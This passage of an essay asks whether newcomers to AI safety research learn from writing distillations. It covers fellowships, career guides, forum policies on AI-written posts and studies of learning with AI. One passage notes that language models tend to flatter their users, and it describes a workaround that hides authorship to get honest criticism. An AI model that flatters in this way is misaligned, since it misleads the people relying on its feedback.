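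An applicant in Australia similarly criticised the opening as too theoretical and suggested writing a short distillation in the first week, getting feedback and then refining it. This would have been a better design, and it fits the evidence that explaining helps more partway through studying than at the end. There appears to be no public report of what the trial groups produced, so the practicum is mainly evidence of what its organisers thought a distiller needed to learn.

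The applicant was already writing a distillation of deep Q-networks, a method for training a system to choose actions by estimating their future rewards, as an AGISF project. They called distillation their "Plan B" in case research engineering did not work out. The applicant was very probably Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer who later described studying for about 20 hours a week on a grant in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. The account lists 17 achievements, including the distillation, reproducing several learning algorithms, and building a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch.

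The distillation was useful to other people, as ARENA used it as teaching material. But Bailey credited their place at SERI MATS to their decision to stop going deeper into reinforcement learning and study transformers. By then, distilling was their "Plan C", behind a research engineering job and independent interpretability research. MATS's *Jay Bailey* records that they later worked on evaluating language models at the UK's AI Security Institute, then moved to Arcadia Impact. Bailey's distillation was a worthwhile by-product of technical study, but it was their engineering skills that got them into research.

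### Paying people to write for AI Safety Info

AI Safety Info, the question-and-answer site started by Rob Miles, hired distillers to write for the site. Its second fellowship ran from July to October 2023 and offered at least five people $2,500 a month (a little over $14 an hour at 40 hours a week). The fellows would work remotely and full-time for three months, editing existing answers and writing new ones.

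The site chose its fellows mainly through a three-day writing event in June, organised with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons. Participants wrote and edited articles for the site, and the organisers considered both the quality of the articles and how much people had helped one another. Applicants would also rank the people they most wanted to work with. The best four entries won between $100 and $1,000, and one other serious entry, drawn at random, won $200.

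AI Safety Info's test matched the job better than the SERI MATS trial did. Hubinger had to guess from an explanation whether its author could do original research, whereas AI Safety Info watched applicants do a small amount of the work it was hiring them for. Its test also took three days rather than six weeks, although those who did not win were not paid.

The fellowships steadily produced answers for a site that aimed to cover hundreds of subtopics. The team later put the site's traffic at about 20,000 unique visitors a month, which one member considered low. The team expected more visitors once Miles promoted the site in his videos. The fellows were close to being independent distillers in Wentworth's sense, except that they wrote many short answers for the public. The fellowships paid people to practise explaining the field, but didn't give them comparable experience of working on an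 open research problem.

### Explainers at the start of a research project

Dovetail, a small research group, has the clearest example of distillation as training. Its founder, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave), started running a three-month fellowship in late 2024. The founder interviewed four of the 14 applicants and accepted three, and a fourth fellow joined from an earlier project. The fellows earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 the founder had paid them about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work.

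By then the fellows had written four explainers, two posts with small original results, two posts on ideas they had not yet formalised, and a few shorter notes, but no papers. The founder thought the fellowship had gone well enough to extend it by four months.

The main argument for the explainers was their timing. At the start of a project, fellows have to read unfamiliar papers and work out what they mean. Writing an explainer records this work and shows them exactly what they don't understand, so they can decide whether to study the subject further. It also gives them practice for describing their own results later. In both this fellowship and the founder's earlier project, people needed about three months to get up to speed, so the explainers probably took up time when the fellows were unlikely to discover much anyway.

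The founder acknowledged that good explainers take a long time and arguably displace new results, and accepted that encouraging them might have been a mistake. But the lack of papers had other plausible causes. A group running experiments on a small model can often finish a paper in three months, even if the outcome surprises them, while agent foundations work tends to take longer. The founder also partly blamed their own inexperience, having produced no result in three years of research. There were only four fellows, each on a separate project, and no comparison group that skipped the explainers, so we can't tell which of these causes mattered most.

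Running the two projects also convinced the founder that writing skill is largely independent of research skill. This is one person's impression of a handful of people, but it is a problem for selecting researchers by their distillations. A judge can reasonably count a misunderstood theorem against an applicant, but clumsy prose may reveal very little about the applicant's research ability. The contest's rubric gave marks for clarity, concision and accessibility as well as depth of understanding.

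## Is it a good use of a junior researcher's time?

Writing a distillation can teach the writer something, help readers, and show a mentor or funder what the writer can do. People debating whether newcomers should write distillations often treat these benefits as one. For example, some argue against writing to learn because the resulting posts are dull, while others argue for publishing because they learned a lot from writing.

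### What readers gain

Issa Rice made the fullest case against the push for distillations that followed Wentworth's call. Rice listed four ways to get more great explanations: encourage people to write them, pay for them, have good explainers mentor others, or study exposition as a science. Wentworth had offered encouragement, and the Berkeley contest had added money. Rice wanted to keep both but distrusted them as main strategies, because they work only if enough people can already explain things well or can teach themselves to. In Rice's view, almost nobody can explain things well reliably, and the skill is hard to learn alone. A course or a few textbooks will usually help bright school students who write terrible mathematical proofs, but there is no equivalent training for explanation. Mentorship addresses this difficulty, but it reaches few people and tends to keep what mentors know within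 a small circle.

*Exposition as science* (Rice, 2022) describes what the scientific approach might involve. One idea is to illustrate a mathematical definition with four kinds of example: obvious and surprising things that satisfy it, and obvious and surprising things that don't. For prime numbers, these might be 7, 2, 8 and 91 (which is 7 × 13). Rice thought most textbooks give mainly the obvious examples. Another idea is to take one kind of explanation and try to write the best version of it. Rice had done this with a blog of solutions to about a third of the exercises in Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. The blog gave alternative proofs, explained how to think about each exercise, let readers ask questions, and had a paid reviewer. A newcomer could start doing any of this right away, although Rice offered no test of whether readers learned more from it.

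Wentworth endorsed the criticism. He wrote that his call had been worth posting because it took him little effort, but that it hadn't addressed the main obstacle to getting more good distillations. He defended paying for distillations if funders can pick out the few great explainers, which he expected to be unusually easy because the work is public and people with less expertise can judge it. The main risk is that readers may feel they have understood something when they haven't, and he suggested they check by using what they think they have learned.

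Readers' experience mostly supports Rice. One commenter strongly agreed with the criticism and said that most distillations on LessWrong, including many of the commenter's own, had been useful as learning exercises but "completely useless for most other people". The later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* thought some of the results were great, but had read enough mediocre ones to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. In the reviewer's view, the influx of distillations had lowered the average quality because most of the writers were still unskilled. These are only two people's impressions, but neither was hostile to the practice, since the commenter wrote distillations and the reviewer thought it reasonable to write one while trying to understand something.

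Both complaints are about publishing. One researcher who had spent months on explanatory writing suspected that they had learned more from it than any reader would, but still thought the time well spent. A newcomer in that position can send the text to the original author, show it to a few friends, or post it on a personal blog as study notes. It belongs on a forum that researchers rely on only if someone from the intended audience has read it and learned something from it. But if the text stays private, strangers can't correct its mistakes and potential mentors won't come across it.

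### What else the writer could be doing

A newcomer who learns a lot from writing a distillation might have learned more from something else. Three guides give an idea of how experienced people have ranked the options. Charlie Rogers-Smith wrote *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) with comments from many researchers. Richard Ngo, whose exercises had included writing a distillation, published *AGI safety career advice* (2023). Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (last updated September 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models.

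| Guide and field | What to do first | Where explanatory writing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers-Smith, theory | Learn about alignment, then absorb one researcher's view of the problem | Distill some of that researcher's work |
| Rogers-Smith, empirical | Learn deep learning, then replicate a few important papers | Perhaps a blog post about the replication |
| Ngo, technical alignment | Find the best available mentor, write code and replicate papers | Very little, since ideas should lead to code or theorems |
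| Ngo, governance | Become an expert on one topic | Write about the topic while learning it |
| Nanda, interpretability | Spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days | Private explanations at first, and public write-ups of one's own results later |

Ngo told junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it produces code or theorems, and that they would have to produce those themselves. His main exception was threat modelling, or working out how AI could lead to catastrophe, and he thought most of that was too vague as well. He was objecting to conceptual work as a research output, so the argument doesn't directly apply to someone who writes a distillation to learn. But the same time could go to replication, which Ngo preferred because it teaches people to implement algorithms, find bugs and interpret results. He wanted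 alignment researchers to learn the field's main ideas eventually, but he ranked empirical skills higher for most people who had already chosen the career.

Ngo's advice on governance was almost the opposite. He listed about two dozen topics he thought needed a world expert, such as how to make an AI chip keep records that nobody can secretly alter. He strongly recommended writing about a topic as well as reading about it, and thought a complete beginner could advance the field's knowledge of one within six months. In governance the finished work is usually a document, so writing is practice for the job. An explainer on these chip records for AI policymakers could also be the first of its kind, whereas a newcomer's explainer on a well-known alignment paper competes with several earlier ones. But Ngo warned that people in governance overrate analysis and underrate proposals, so the explainer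 should lead to a proposal.

Nanda's guide uses "distillation" in a different sense, for the last phase of a research project, when researchers condense their own findings into a few claims and write them up. He tells beginners to leave this until they have done some small projects. When a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area, Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably teach someone more about whether interpretability suited them than a lot of reading and thinking. MATS has also moved toward favoring project work when it selects applicants.

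Nanda did keep the part of distilling that seems to teach the most. He has beginners explain each important technique to a language model given a survey of the field, ask for criticism, and revise until they get everything right. Since models tend to flatter their users, he recommends telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation. This gives beginners practice at explaining without the days of polishing that a public post needs.

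A single distillation takes little of a junior researcher's time. One writer needed three days to distill Wentworth's mathematical post, about the time needed for one of Nanda's small projects. Someone who writes one distillation and learns little has therefore lost about as much time as someone whose first experiment fails. The objection applies much more strongly to a newcomer who spends months on explainers and never tries anything else.

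The answer also depends on the kind of research. In empirical work, people who replicate a paper can check their results against the original. Rogers-Smith compared replication to training wheels, because the learner knows that the algorithm works and what good performance looks like. Replication could also help with getting hired. In 2022 DeepMind said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Distilling an empirical paper doesn't give the learner that check or practice in engineering.

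*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* acknowledges that good real-world feedback is harder to get in theoretical research, but argues that researchers can get enough to make steady progress. It describes a theorist as someone who explores data and gradually builds an intuition for what is going on. Inventing and working through examples for a distillation is direct practice at this. The distillation can even meet Ngo's standard if the writer proves a theorem that the source only sketched, or finds a small case in which a claim fails.

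The support for this route is weaker than it looks, though. Rogers-Smith repeatedly apologised for not knowing much about theoretical work, and explained "distilling" as "summarising", which is what Wentworth complained about. For mathematical alignment, he suggested reading about a topic for roughly 50 hours, then spending another 50 trying to say something new, or distilling if that was too hard. He also warned that theory builds fewer transferable skills. 80,000 Hours (2023), a career-advice organisation, noted that theory offers fewer jobs, especially for people who carry out projects that others lead. Distilling therefore seems to be the best training for the part of the field with the fewest jobs.

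### What a mentor can infer from the text

A mentor can read a distillation in a few minutes, while supervising a trial project takes much longer. But it is hard to know whose approval counts. In the discussion of Rice's criticism, one commenter described misleading explanations that become very popular, and others that every expert admires but beginners misunderstand. Upvotes from newcomers are therefore poor evidence that a writer has understood the source, and the source's author may praise a text that helps nobody else. A mentor can test understanding by asking for a distillation of something the mentor knows in detail. Even then, a good distillation shows only that the writer can follow someone else's result. It is little evidence that they could choose a worthwhile question, and Dovetail's founder came to think that writing and research skill are largely separate.

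A commenter on *Call For Distillers* had a different worry, that a distillation could damage its writer's reputation. They had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language with more examples, intending to post it on a blog and credit the original author with the ideas and structure. When they described the plan on a Reddit forum for academics, several people called it stealing and said anyone considering it was unfit to be a graduate student. The commenter concluded that academia has established forms for reviews and journalism but none for a close retelling of a single source, and advised distillers to consider not publishing.

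Another commenter thought such a reaction very unlikely, because academics generally like it when people try to understand their work. A sentence at the top that names and links to the source would almost always be enough. This view seems more accurate for alignment, where Wentworth and others have openly asked for distillations. The Reddit thread was also a poor test, because the original post said the writer meant to "publish" the piece, which many readers took to mean in a journal. But the hostility continued after the writer explained, so someone applying for a doctorate in another field should be careful. The safest course is to show the author a draft and to add plenty of new material, such as original examples and a section on where the argument fails, so that the text is hard to mistake for a copy.

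### When a model can write the explanation

AI models can now explain most papers competently in minutes and then answer questions about them. A discussion under Rice's post distinguished written explanation from teaching, which is easier because a teacher can notice that a student is confused and change course. Teaching used to require a knowledgeable person for every student, but a reader can now question a model about a paper. That reader has less need for a fixed text, and very little need for one that only shortens the original. Human distillers are still useful when the model has nothing good to work from, for example when a researcher has never written an idea down. This favours Wentworth's adjunct distiller, a role that few beginners can fill.

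The forums where newcomers post distillations have responded with new rules. LessWrong's policy, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, including human drafts that a model has substantially revised. Light editing and help with research are exempt. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector, and is unlikely to approve a new user's post if most of it is in AI blocks. The moderators reasoned that readers want to know what the author thinks, and that an author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim should not have to admit that they didn't write it and don't believe it.

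The Effective Altruism Forum is more permissive. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) at first required authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed help that didn't matter, while others claimed to have heavily edited posts that had taken little effort. Since July 2026 the forum has scanned every post and, where the scan finds enough AI writing, labelled it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Moderators also move low-quality posts off the front page, and they say that fully AI-written posts are overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic.

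These rules protect readers better than they help mentors. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's policy pointed out that someone can accept a model's faulty reasoning and restate it in their own words, while someone else can check every step and let the model write the draft. A detector will flag the second person. Nanda raised a similar objection on LessWrong. He often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up in his style, and edits the result. He thought the rule would force him to label several popular posts, including his guide for beginners. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. A commenter on the same announcement called writing something yourself "a proof-of-work", meaning that the effort is evidence, and thought AI greatly weakens it.

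What the writer learns depends on how they use the model. The best evidence is Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), because its task closely resembles a first distillation. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

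| Outcome | Effect of access to AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the first essay, when AI was allowed | 0.34 |
| Test immediately afterwards, without AI | 0.28 |
| Test a week later, without AI | 0.21 |
| Quality of the essay a week later, without AI | 0.24 |

Students with access to AI learned more even though they spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. This is some evidence against the view that people learn mostly from the writing itself. In the conversation logs, about 61% of those who used AI had it explain things to them, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work seem to be an exception, because they handed in better first essays than students without AI but had lost that advantage a week later.

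That last comparison is weak. If about half the students had access and 70% of those used it, only about seven people handed over the work, and they chose to do so. Still, a mentor should worry about this pattern, because a mentor would normally see only the first essay.

Smaller experiments also suggest that the kind of help matters. An, Acharya and Liu (2025) found in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* that data-science students answered 89% of questions correctly in a week with AI-written quizzes and 73% in a week without them, though the two weeks' material may have differed in difficulty. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students wrote an essay before and after a ten-minute learning session. Richer conversations with a model did not clearly lead to better learning, though with so few students only a large difference would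 have shown up. A distiller can reasonably ask a model for quizzes, explanations and criticism, but should rebuild the argument and write the first draft alone.

A working replication, like a clear explainer, is now weaker evidence that the person who submitted it understands the material, since models write code as readily as prose. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

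A mentor with only a few candidates can get better evidence by reading each candidate's distillation and then talking to them for 15 minutes. Someone who has explained the gold-mining game, for example, should be able to say why the rule for even numbers fails with two miners, and work out what changes if each bar takes three people to carry.
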